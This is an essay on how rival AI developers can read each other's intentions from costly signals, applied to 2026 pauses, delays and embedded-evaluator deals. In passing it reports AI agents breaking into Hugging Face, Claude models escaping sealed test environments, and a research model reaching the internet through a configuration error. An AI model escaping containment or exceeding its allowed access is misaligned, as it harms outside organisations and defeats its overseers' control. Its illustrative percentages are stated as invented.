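Experts disagree about whether the talks can go much further. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump finds it easier to approve them because he is confident of the American lead, but Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He thought September's modest results might already be near the limit of what the relationship allows. If both are right, the talks could get harder as the gap narrows, which is when the danger is greatest according to power transition theory.

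The incident channel could be useful even without a wider agreement, but it depends on companies reporting their incidents. Triolo points out that both governments would first have to require their major developers to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. California already requires incident reports, but they go to the state, which has no part in the arrangement with Beijing. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

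## How a rival's intentions are inferred

A developer has to infer from what its rival says and does whether the rival is satisfied or revisionist. Both types may make the same promises and publish the same documents, so the developer has to consider how likely each type would have been to act as the rival did.

In the examples below, a satisfied rival is willing to hold back, while a revisionist always races and hopes others hold back. Real developers are harder to classify, because a company that only wants a higher rank may still follow the norms.

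### How evidence changes a belief

Suppose an observer thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival is satisfied. The rival then does something that a satisfied actor would do with probability *a* and a revisionist with probability *b*. By Bayes' rule, the observer's new belief should be

*pa*/(*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The percentages in the table are invented.

| What the rival does | Satisfied actors that would do it | Revisionists that would do it | Belief before | Belief after |
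|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety statement | 95% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Delays a finished model at real cost | 60% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Later breaches a norm | 10% | 40% | 0.75 | 0.43 |

The statement is cheap talk. The speaker gives up nothing by making it, so almost every actor makes it and the observer learns almost nothing. Later statements add even less than the first, because a revisionist willing to mislead others once will probably repeat the same words every time. Even if each statement counted as independent evidence, thirteen of them would raise the belief that the rival is satisfied only from 0.50 to 0.67. The delay is more informative because a satisfied actor is three times as likely as a revisionist to accept it. If the rival had been able to delay and had chosen not to, the belief would have fallen to 0.33.

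The breach doesn't prove that the rival is revisionist, because satisfied actors also make mistakes and sometimes give in to pressure. A second costly delay would bring the belief that the rival is satisfied back up to 0.69.

With the assurance payoffs used earlier, holding back is the better choice only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. If satisfied rivals always hold back and revisionists always race, the observer must be more than two-thirds confident that the rival is satisfied. The observer should therefore race after the statement, hold back after the delay and race again after the breach.

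That may still be too optimistic, because a satisfied rival can have doubts of its own. If there is only an 80 percent chance that a satisfied rival will hold back, the observer must be at least 83 percent sure that the rival is satisfied, and the delay no longer gives enough reassurance. Each developer has to be convinced that the other is satisfied and that the other trusts it.

Nobody has data on how often revisionist developers delay their models, so real observers have to guess these percentages, and the result depends heavily on the guess. If half of all revisionists would have accepted the delay, for example, the belief rises only to 0.55.

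### When a signal separates the types

A delay is informative because it costs a revisionist more than the revisionist thinks it is worth. Let a satisfied actor gain *G* from being trusted and pay *c* for the signal, and let a revisionist gain *G′* and pay *c′*. The signal fully separates the two types when

*c* ≤ *G* and *c′* > *G′*.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a credible signal must require a large sacrifice from a dishonest sender but need not require any from an honest one. Only an actor satisfied with the shared norms will then send it.

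A revisionist may also gain more than a satisfied rival from being trusted. Suppose the satisfied rival has the assurance payoffs from the first section, the revisionist has those of the prisoner's dilemma, and a point is worth the same to both. If trusted, the satisfied rival goes from joint racing (2) to joint restraint (4), a gain of 2. The revisionist goes from joint racing (1) to racing against a restrained rival (5), a gain of 4. A separating signal must therefore make the satisfied rival lose at most 2 points and the revisionist more than 4. If a gesture meant a loss of 3 points for either of them, only the revisionist would make it, and an observer who understood this would trust the rival less after seeing it.

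Those gains are for a single round. Over many rounds, a satisfied rival gains 2 per round, while a revisionist gains 4 per round, but only until others notice that it is racing. At a discount factor of 0.9, trust is worth 20 in total to the satisfied rival. To the revisionist it is worth 4 if others notice after one round, 18.7 if they notice after six, and 20.9 if they notice after seven. A gesture that lowers both rivals' payoffs equally can therefore separate them only if others notice racing within six rounds.

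Short lags also make it less urgent to know whether a rival wants to overturn the norms, because the threat of retaliation can then deter even a developer with the revisionist's payoffs from breaking them.

The best signals are actions that burden a revisionist more than other developers because of what it plans to do. Giving an outside evaluator standing access is a nuisance for any developer, which has to spend staff time and protect its secrets, but a developer that plans to race in secret also runs a high risk of discovery.

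### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic note or a company's safety pledge, gets its meaning from an understanding shared by sender and receiver. Honest and dishonest actors can send it equally easily. An index is conduct or a characteristic that the observer believes is actually connected to what the actor can do or wants to do. For example, the share of its computing power that a developer spends on safety research is an index of its priorities.

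Jervis warned that actors can manipulate indices too, once they know what observers are looking at. If rivals judged a developer by the size of its safety team, the developer could move engineers into that team without changing their work.

He also noticed that governments take many signals seriously even though bluffing would be easy. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) quotes his remark that President Kennedy's moves in the Berlin crisis of 1961 were "cheap" and did little to improve the American military position.

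### Tied hands and sunk costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make their statements credible. They tie their hands when they do something that will hurt them later only if they fail to follow through, such as making a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking. They sink costs when they accept a loss immediately, for instance by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this creates a greater risk of war, because a leader who can't back down may have to fight.

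A chief executive who has staked the company's reputation on a threat to race after a breach may feel forced to carry it out even when the breach turns out to be a misunderstanding.

Martin (2010) notes in *International Institutions* that scholars often confused commitment with signalling before Fearon distinguished them. A commitment changes what an actor will later find worthwhile, while a signal reveals what the actor already wants. A law that fines developers for skipping safety tests can make a revisionist comply, but once every developer has to obey it, compliance no longer shows which ones are satisfied with the norms.

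Yoder argues that tying one's hands, which means accepting a penalty for breaking one's word, works much better for threats than for reassurance. In principle it should suit both, because an honest actor never incurs the penalty. But voters tend to punish leaders who back down from a threat, and seldom punish them for being tougher on an adversary than they promised. A promise of restraint can also leave a country exposed to others besides the rival it wants to reassure.

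Both difficulties apply to AI companies. Investors who would punish a missed revenue target may welcome a model that comes out earlier than promised. And if Anthropic slowed down to reassure OpenAI, it would also lose ground to Google.

Markets may sometimes help reveal a rival's intentions. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, an article in the British Journal of Political Science, presents a model in which leaders who intend to cooperate can reveal this just by saying so, provided that businesses make expensive adjustments because they expect cooperation. Something similar might happen if a developer announced a six-month delay, its customers signed with competitors, and its data-centre partners rented the spare chips to others. The announcement would then have cost the developer something even if it was lying. But if customers wait and partners hold on to the chips,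 a developer loses little by lying, so the announcement is weak evidence of its intentions.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Quek expands Fearon's two kinds of costly signal to four by distinguishing whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and whether the amount depends on the sender keeping its word. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the same four kinds to AI.

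| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | later, but only if it breaks its word | public commitments to test models, votes in international bodies |
| Sunk | now, whatever it does afterwards | large investments in testing facilities, licensing requirements |
| Installment | later, whatever it does | continuing verification of AI systems, tools that account for the use of chips in data centres |
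| Reducible | now, but it can recover some of the cost by keeping its word | more interpretable models, work on technical standards |

Interpretable models, whose inner workings people can inspect, may be expensive to develop. The benefits offset some of that expense only for a company that intends to check its models for hidden faults.

Reducible costs therefore fit the separating condition well. Suppose each developer placed a deposit of 5 with an outside body, which would return 4 if the developer kept the norms for a period. A satisfied developer would pay a net 1 and gain 2 from being trusted. A revisionist would lose the full 5 to gain 4. This works even if no developer is better or richer than another, but the outside body must be able to tell whether a developer has complied.

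CSET's report also discusses Anthropic's delayed release of Claude. Anthropic had a working version in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back until another company had put out a similarly capable product. The report treats the delay as an installment cost, since Anthropic gave up income and attention that it could not recover later. It takes the delay as a sign that the company wanted to avoid a rush to market. The delay might have had other causes, though, such as a shortage of computing power to serve customers. It also could not have reassured a rival that didn't know at the time that the model was ready.

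Judging a competitor in public can cause trouble. Helen Toner, one of the report's three authors, was on OpenAI's board when Sam Altman complained to her that the report criticised OpenAI while praising Anthropic. The board dismissed Altman a few weeks later. Quek's staff page at the University of Hong Kong lists the report as the one that "triggered the OpenAI implosion", but the order of events doesn't prove that it did.

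A signal also becomes less informative once everyone sends it. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* (University of Maryland) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic issued a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because of its hacking abilities. Later that month, CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) pointed to a TIME article on how leading companies were increasingly restricting access to their strongest models. If 60 percent of satisfied developers and 55 percent of revisionists would restrict a dangerous model, seeing a developer do so raises the probability that it is satisfied only from 0.50 to 0.52. Restricting access can also make commercial sense, because selected partners may pay well for early access.

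CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that some signals are unintentional and that companies may weigh sacrifices differently from governments. For example, an American official may see a delayed release as a large sacrifice even though the company's engineers wanted the extra month anyway.

### Small gestures and large ones

Quek tested the four kinds of cost in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults. Participants read that one country had threatened another with war over territory and had accepted some cost in making the threat. They then rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry it out.

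| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds of cost, participants found a low-cost signal no more credible than a costless one. Fearon had suggested that this would happen because an actor who meant the threat would have accepted a higher cost. Only reducible costs made a threat more credible even when they were low. Among high-cost signals, those with installment costs had the weakest effect, and Quek found no statistically significant difference between them and a costless signal.

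Comparisons between rows are less reliable because wording alone made a large difference to the scores. A free threat scored anywhere from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on how the experiment described the absence of a cost. Another limitation is that participants were judging threats, and people may judge promises of restraint differently. But the results give developers reason to doubt that token gestures, such as a small grant for safety research, will convince a suspicious rival.

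### Reassurance by steps

Large gestures are more convincing, but they are more dangerous if the rival is hostile. The political scientist Andrew Kydd proposed that wary states start with something of moderate importance and move on to larger matters if that goes well. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present his model as a two-round game.

In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. A benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other, while a hostile player gets the reverse. Either type gets 0 if both defect and −1 if the other exploits it. The first round is worth α times as much as the second. Each player starts by assigning probability *t* to the other being benign.

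A hostile player that cooperates in the first round gives up α whatever the other player does, but has a chance *t* of meeting a benign player that it can exploit for 2 in the second round. It therefore reveals itself in the first round if α is greater than 2*t*. A benign player loses α by cooperating with a hostile one but gains α by cooperating with another benign one, so its expected loss from cooperating is only α(1 − 2*t*). It cooperates if this loss is less than 2*t*.

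| Initial trust | Smallest first step that exposes a hostile player | Largest first step a benign player will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.50 |

Below the range in the table, hostile players can pretend to be benign without losing too much, and above it, benign players are too frightened to cooperate. Kydd concluded that such a range always exists, so benign states can always find a way to reassure each other, however little they trust each other at the start.

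Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory and found it partly right. As predicted, benign players recognised each other best when the stakes of the first round were intermediate. But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts, remained uncertain even after the most credible signals, and did worse when they began with little trust. One reason may be that the range of workable first steps is narrow when trust is low. At *t* = 0.1, a first step of 0.15 is too small to expose a hostile player, and one of 0.30 is too large for a benign player to risk.

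Two developers could begin by exchanging incident reports, then give the same evaluator access, and only later agree to hold back a model. This would work less well if a single model might decide the contest, because a developer that wanted to overturn the norms would keep its earlier promises and break the one to hold back that model.

Some first steps carry little risk because their value depends less on what the rival does. In the late 1980s, Mikhail Gorbachev released dissidents from internal exile and relaxed censorship, which increased Western trust without giving any Western army an advantage. A developer could similarly protect its whistleblowers or let its safety staff stop a release. Protecting whistleblowers would put it at almost no disadvantage if rivals race, although a safety veto could still delay a model.

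### Why a rising rival hides its aims

Reassurance is hardest when power is shifting. Yoder argues that a weak but rising state has to cooperate with stronger states whatever its aims, because they could still stop its rise. If it is revisionist, it does best to cooperate while it grows and pursue its real aims once it is strong. A rising state's cooperation is therefore a poor guide to what it will do later. American observers faced this problem with China in the early 2000s, when China had shown little revisionism but would have had reason to cooperate whether or not it was revisionist.

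Revisionists will not always hide their aims. A state that wants something badly enough will prefer to take it now and accept the opposition. A revisionist is therefore most likely to wait if its aims are moderate or it has a very good prospect of becoming stronger.

The argument applies only partly to companies. The United States can try to hold back a Chinese developer by restricting its access to chips, so the developer has much to gain from looking harmless. Anthropic can't do the same to Meta. It can lobby for rules, compete harder or keep Meta out of a standards group, but antitrust law limits how far it can join with others to exclude a competitor. A rising American company therefore has less reason to hide its aims, so its conduct while it is behind may be somewhat more informative about them.

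Evidence of a rival's intentions is strongest when breaking a safety norm would have benefited the rival. If two companies are level and one still delays its model to comply, the other learns far more from that delay than from good conduct that required little sacrifice.

Yoder describes two ways the stronger side can make pretending less attractive. It can hedge by taking limited precautions however well the rising state behaves, which leaves a pretender with less to gain. Or it can withdraw from a region, so that a revisionist state no longer needs to restrain itself and may show what it wants. A leading developer could hedge by keeping enough computing power in reserve to respond to a breach. It could also stop objecting to small breaches for a while and see whether a rival took advantage. This test would be reasonable for late system cards, but not for norms whose breach could cause a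 disaster.

### Ambiguous motives

Even conduct that everyone can see may have several explanations. Yoder lists four possible reasons for China's claims in the South China Sea: natural resources, military power in the region, control of shipping and national identity. If China wants the islands for their resources, the claims are little evidence of whether it accepts the wider order, whereas a wish to control shipping would matter much more to the United States. A revisionist state has reason to offer a harmless explanation, as Nazi Germany did when it presented its expansion in the 1930s as an effort to unite ethnic Germans.

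Observers can also mistake a satisfied rival for a hostile one. In the late nineteenth century, the United States quarrelled with Britain in the western hemisphere and kept its tariffs high while Britain maintained open trade. Some of this looked hostile, but once the local disputes were over, the two countries turned out to agree on most larger questions. The tariffs also let the United States benefit from British free trade without contributing to it. Similarly, a small AI company that uses shared safety tests but does nothing to develop them may be satisfied with the norms and happy to let richer companies pay.

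Suppose a developer refuses to admit an evaluator and says it has to protect its training methods. That may be the real reason, or the developer may be planning to race. A rival could propose an arrangement that removes the stated objection, such as having the evaluator report only how capable the models are. If the developer refuses this too, the harmless explanation becomes less likely.

In bargaining, by contrast, actors exaggerate how much they disagree. A company that threatens to leave a standards group may only want better terms. Yoder notes that statements about priorities are more believable in bargaining than in reassurance, because an actor that says it cares more about one issue weakens its claim on the others. In the 1960s, the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its promise to defend Berlin more credible. Similarly, a developer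 that offers to accept strict tests in exchange for more flexible deadlines gives its rivals some evidence of what it wants.

### How observers really judge

Political leaders often don't judge intentions the way these models assume. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used archives to study how British officials judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Leaders relied heavily on vivid personal impressions and their existing theories. Intelligence agencies paid most attention to military capabilities, which they were trained to count. Neither group consistently gave costly signals the weight these models predict.

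Personal impressions can mislead or help. Neville Chamberlain left his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 believing Hitler would keep his word. Talks with Gorbachev helped convince Ronald Reagan that Soviet aims had changed. American intelligence analysts, who were watching the Soviet armed forces, took longer to reach that view.

AI companies could make both kinds of mistake. Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic once worked at OpenAI, so the two companies' leaders may trust their old impressions of each other more than anything in a system card. Their analysts can count a rival's chips and compare its test scores, but these measure what the rival can do, not what it intends.

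Experiments give a more favourable picture of costly signals. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, put hypothetical cases to members of the Israeli parliament and found that both tied hands and sunk costs influenced how resolved they thought a country was. But how credible the politicians found the same signals varied with their views on foreign policy. In an earlier experiment that Quek describes, resolved players were more likely to sink costs, as theory predicts, yet players who saw those signals gave way no more often than players who didn't. The archives may be the better guide to practice, because leaders in a real crisis have dozens of other things to look at, while survey respondents consider one signal at a time.

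Two observers with different starting beliefs can disagree without either being irrational. After the costly delay in the earlier example, someone who began at 0.50 reaches 0.75, while someone who began at 0.10 reaches only 0.25. The sceptic would need three such delays before restraint became worthwhile. People also tend to blame a rival's bad conduct on its character and their own on circumstances. A developer that wants to race has an interest in concluding that its rival can't be trusted.

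One way to avoid these biases is to choose the evidence in advance. PoliSciData's *China’s Leadership Tours Point More to Status Quo Than Global Revisionism* summarises a study by Scott Kastner and Phillip Saunders, who predicted where China's leaders would travel if the country were revisionist or satisfied with the status quo. They then compared these predictions with the trips top Chinese leaders made from 1998 to 2008. The pattern fitted a satisfied state better, although the leaders also visited some governments that Western countries treated as outcasts.

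Because a leader's time is limited, travel is harder to fake than a speech. But in those years a rising revisionist state would have had good reason to look satisfied, and it might have sent its leaders to much the same places.

### What to look for in a developer

Termine and Natalizia's *China may be challenging the US-led international order* contrasts China with pre-war Japan on five observable points: military build-up, use of force, treatment of regional security arrangements, alliances and territorial claims. Japan left the League of Nations in 1933 and made 13 new territorial demands, whereas China joined the main American-sponsored security forums and pressed old claims harder without adding new ones. These points separate open challengers from gradual ones fairly well, but are less useful for telling a gradual challenger from a satisfied state that is growing.

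Computing power is also a weak indicator, since every ambitious developer buys as many chips as it can. Indicators are more useful when satisfied and revisionist developers would behave differently on them. The entries in the table are judgments, and several rows may share a single cause. For example, a developer that is short of money might delay less, admit fewer evaluators and oppose expensive rules. An observer who counted these as three separate signs of revisionism would be too confident.

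| Indicator | Satisfied developer | Revisionist developer | How easily faked | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety statements | makes them | makes them too | very easily | advice from lawyers or publicists |
| Delay after a failed test | delays even when a rival is close | delays only when it costs little | with difficulty, if outsiders know that the model was otherwise ready | technical faults, too few chips to serve customers |
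| Outside evaluators | gives them standing access and lets them publish | allows short visits on its own terms | easily for one visit, much less so for standing access | fear of leaks, a shortage of good evaluators |
| Changes to its own rules | explains them before they affect a model | loosens them when a model is about to fail | fairly easily, through vague wording | new evidence, a change in the law |
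| Response to its own breach | reports it and repairs the damage | hides it or redefines the rule | easily, if nobody else can investigate | an honest dispute over what the rule means |
| Lobbying | supports rules that would slow it down too | supports rules that mainly bind its rivals | with some difficulty, where disclosure is compulsory | disagreement about which regulator should act |
| Conduct after taking the lead | keeps running the same tests | drops tests once rivals can't respond | with difficulty over a long period | old tests that no longer fit new models |

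## What the pauses and pledges of 2026 reveal

Between July and December 2026, AI developers paused training, delayed models and promised to let outsiders in. Some of these acts required a far greater sacrifice than a safety statement does, so they show how much an observer can learn from signals in practice. The observer has to compare a committed developer, which will give something up to keep the shared norms, with an indifferent one, which keeps them only if it has another reason, such as the fear of a lawsuit.

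### The incidents and Amodei's appeal

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, similar problems came to light at other developers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how Anthropic's Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into the systems of outside organisations. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

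Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The second was his fear that within six to twelve months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that developers take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm that they had, but he did not propose halting training.

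His plan had three steps. Each developer would give evaluators employee-like access, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

Altman agreed on 12 September and promised the same access at OpenAI. Musk replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that the reply did not endorse any specific policy. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. Alexandr Wang of Meta gave his own warning about superintelligence in November.

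Making these statements required no sacrifice, and neither did signing the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which shares its name with Amodei's proposal. An indifferent developer would have had good reason to sound concerned that autumn. Musk's later comments were slightly more informative. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would limit misuse, but developers could still race internally.

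### OpenAI's pauses

In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access before restarting training.

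The pause delayed OpenAI by 11 days in a close race. But the company could end it whenever it chose, and outsiders had little way to check the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during the summer, and said in October that they had not verified the fixes for those.

An indifferent developer would probably have paused too, because escaped agents can damage the developer's own systems and expose it to claims from victims. The pause is therefore weak evidence of commitment. It isn't evidence of indifference either, because a committed developer would have done much the same.

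OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that holds back a model loses sales as well as time, so this is somewhat stronger evidence than the pauses in training. But outsiders can't tell how dangerous the model was, and an indifferent company might also have held it back to avoid another incident. Gray Swan was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by December, so the decision probably delayed OpenAI by a few months at most.

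### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, when it learns from a very large body of data. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

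Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a typical lead is three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half of it. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google's releases make Anthropic's delay better evidence of commitment, but they also mean the delay does less to slow the race.

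No outsider has confirmed that Anthropic could have started in November, so the delay may not have been a choice. Suppose 30 percent of committed developers and 10 percent of indifferent ones would choose a six-week delay, and another 30 percent of each would be delayed by technical trouble and call it a choice. An observer who initially saw a 50 percent chance that the developer was committed should raise that to 60 percent after the delay, or to 75 percent if an evaluator confirmed that the delay was a free choice. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how much outside confirmation could strengthen the evidence from a delay that has already happened.

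Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, but the timing was probably convenient. The company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to a Bulgarian article, *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). A company gives up less by pausing releases just after putting new models on sale.

### Fourteen days

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei recommended that Congress require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

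A waiting period limits how many generations of models can help to build their successors in one year. The maximum is 26 with a 14-day wait, about six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. Developers now produce far fewer than 26 generations a year, so the promise barely constrains Anthropic. It would constrain Anthropic much more if AI could build a new generation within days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise far too small. He supposes that, once recursive self-improvement takes off, a critical level of capability is six generations of Claude away. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, whereas Amodei's proposed law would add 360 to 540 days. These figures are upper limits, because older models can continue the research during the waits.

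Anthropic called the promise an experiment, and it can drop the rule at any time. Outsiders would also need access to its internal records to know whether it was following the rule. An indifferent developer could make this promise almost as easily as a committed one.

### From pledge to access

Anthropic and OpenAI had both admitted evaluators by the end of November, but on very different terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems by 15 October. OpenAI announced four arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

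| Arrangement | Scope | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | six people with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams | no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | six people for four months, studying whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI selects the employees they may speak to |
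| METR at OpenAI | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | may not publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | analysis of what happens inside models during training | mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

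Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly question them. Apollo has some similar rights under its terms with OpenAI, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect secrets, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

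OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. As thezvi points out, none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was one of the main jobs Amodei proposed for embedded evaluators. Assessors also can't read staff's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees the company dismissed, who called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise". Korbak may have a grievance, but he had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

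OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The terms have improved since the summer. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (Soni and Mehraj) reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher for the July and August pilot. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work under the new agreement.

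Anthropic's arrangements have weaknesses too. It first named Accenture as an embedded evaluator, although the two companies run a joint business group and Anthropic pays for the work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Six people may also be too few. The security specialist Jacob Krell argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the six will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

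GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. METR published one result about Anthropic in November: the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Publishing this is only a limited test of METR's independence, because the finding might alarm safety researchers but please investors.

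To see what the two outcomes are worth as evidence, suppose developers under this kind of pressure respond as follows:

| Response | Committed developers | Indifferent developers | Belief after, starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-employee access and a right to publish | 40% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Short, limited assessments | 45% | 45% | 0.50 |
| No embedded evaluators | 15% | 35% | 0.30 |

On these invented figures, limited assessments are not evidence either way, because a committed developer might offer them as a first step and the other kind might offer them to satisfy critics. Altman's promise of full access makes them slight evidence against commitment, since a committed developer that had made that promise would be more likely to provide full access.

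### What a developer does alone

Amodei separated the step Anthropic would take alone from the steps that needed others. The waiting period Anthropic has adopted for itself is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it wants the law to impose on everyone.

Amodei may still be sincere, since a committed developer that doubts its rivals may hold back only a little until the law binds them too. But an indifferent developer might also support such a law, so support for it is weak evidence of a developer's type. The steps a developer takes alone are stronger evidence, but a careful company will keep them small.

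Altman did not make his promise conditional on a new law. ABC News reported that he welcomed federal standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, so the company had no obvious excuse when its access terms fell short.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also been working together on safety for several weeks by mid-September. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relays this from a Bloomberg report of a briefing by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. Lehane compared the work to safety cooperation between aviation companies, but gave no details that would let an outsider judge what the companies gave up for it. Rivals that warn each other about attacks all benefit immediately, so even those indifferent to safety norms would take part.

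An agreement on speed would demand much more and carry more legal risk. Kitson describes a proposed antitrust exemption from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would cover only shared data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Amodei wants limited exemptions for wider safety cooperation, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

### Lawsuits and share sales

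Fear of liability could explain much of what OpenAI did. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company worried about lawsuits would stop the dangerous activity, repair the flaw, warn the victims and control what outsiders could publish.

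That explanation fits Anthropic's delay less well, since Amodei said no incident had caused it, although Anthropic had incidents of its own to worry about. In a June essay, before the Hugging Face attack, he had also called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes. Liability for the July attack therefore can't explain why he first wanted stricter rules, but it may explain why other developers became more willing to listen.

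Critics also suspected that Anthropic wanted to look responsible before it sold shares to the public. It had already filed a confidential draft prospectus when Amodei called for pacing, and its shares began trading in November. A reputation for safety could reassure investors who feared regulation or a disaster. But most investors also want growth, which delaying the next model puts at risk. Amodei's essay about the delay came out after the listing, so it could not have helped sell the first shares.

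OpenAI, by contrast, put off its listing while it continued its safety work, so preparing to sell shares can't fully explain why both companies slowed down. Postponing a listing can be costly because it delays access to new capital, but a company facing lawsuits and bad publicity might have waited anyway.

### Do slowdown proposals protect incumbents?

Some critics say the leading developers want to slow AI down to protect their position. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video tools company, said that rules for frontier developers would let the incumbents "close the club behind them". He also objected that Amodei had not explained who would control the officials who could stop a model. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly.

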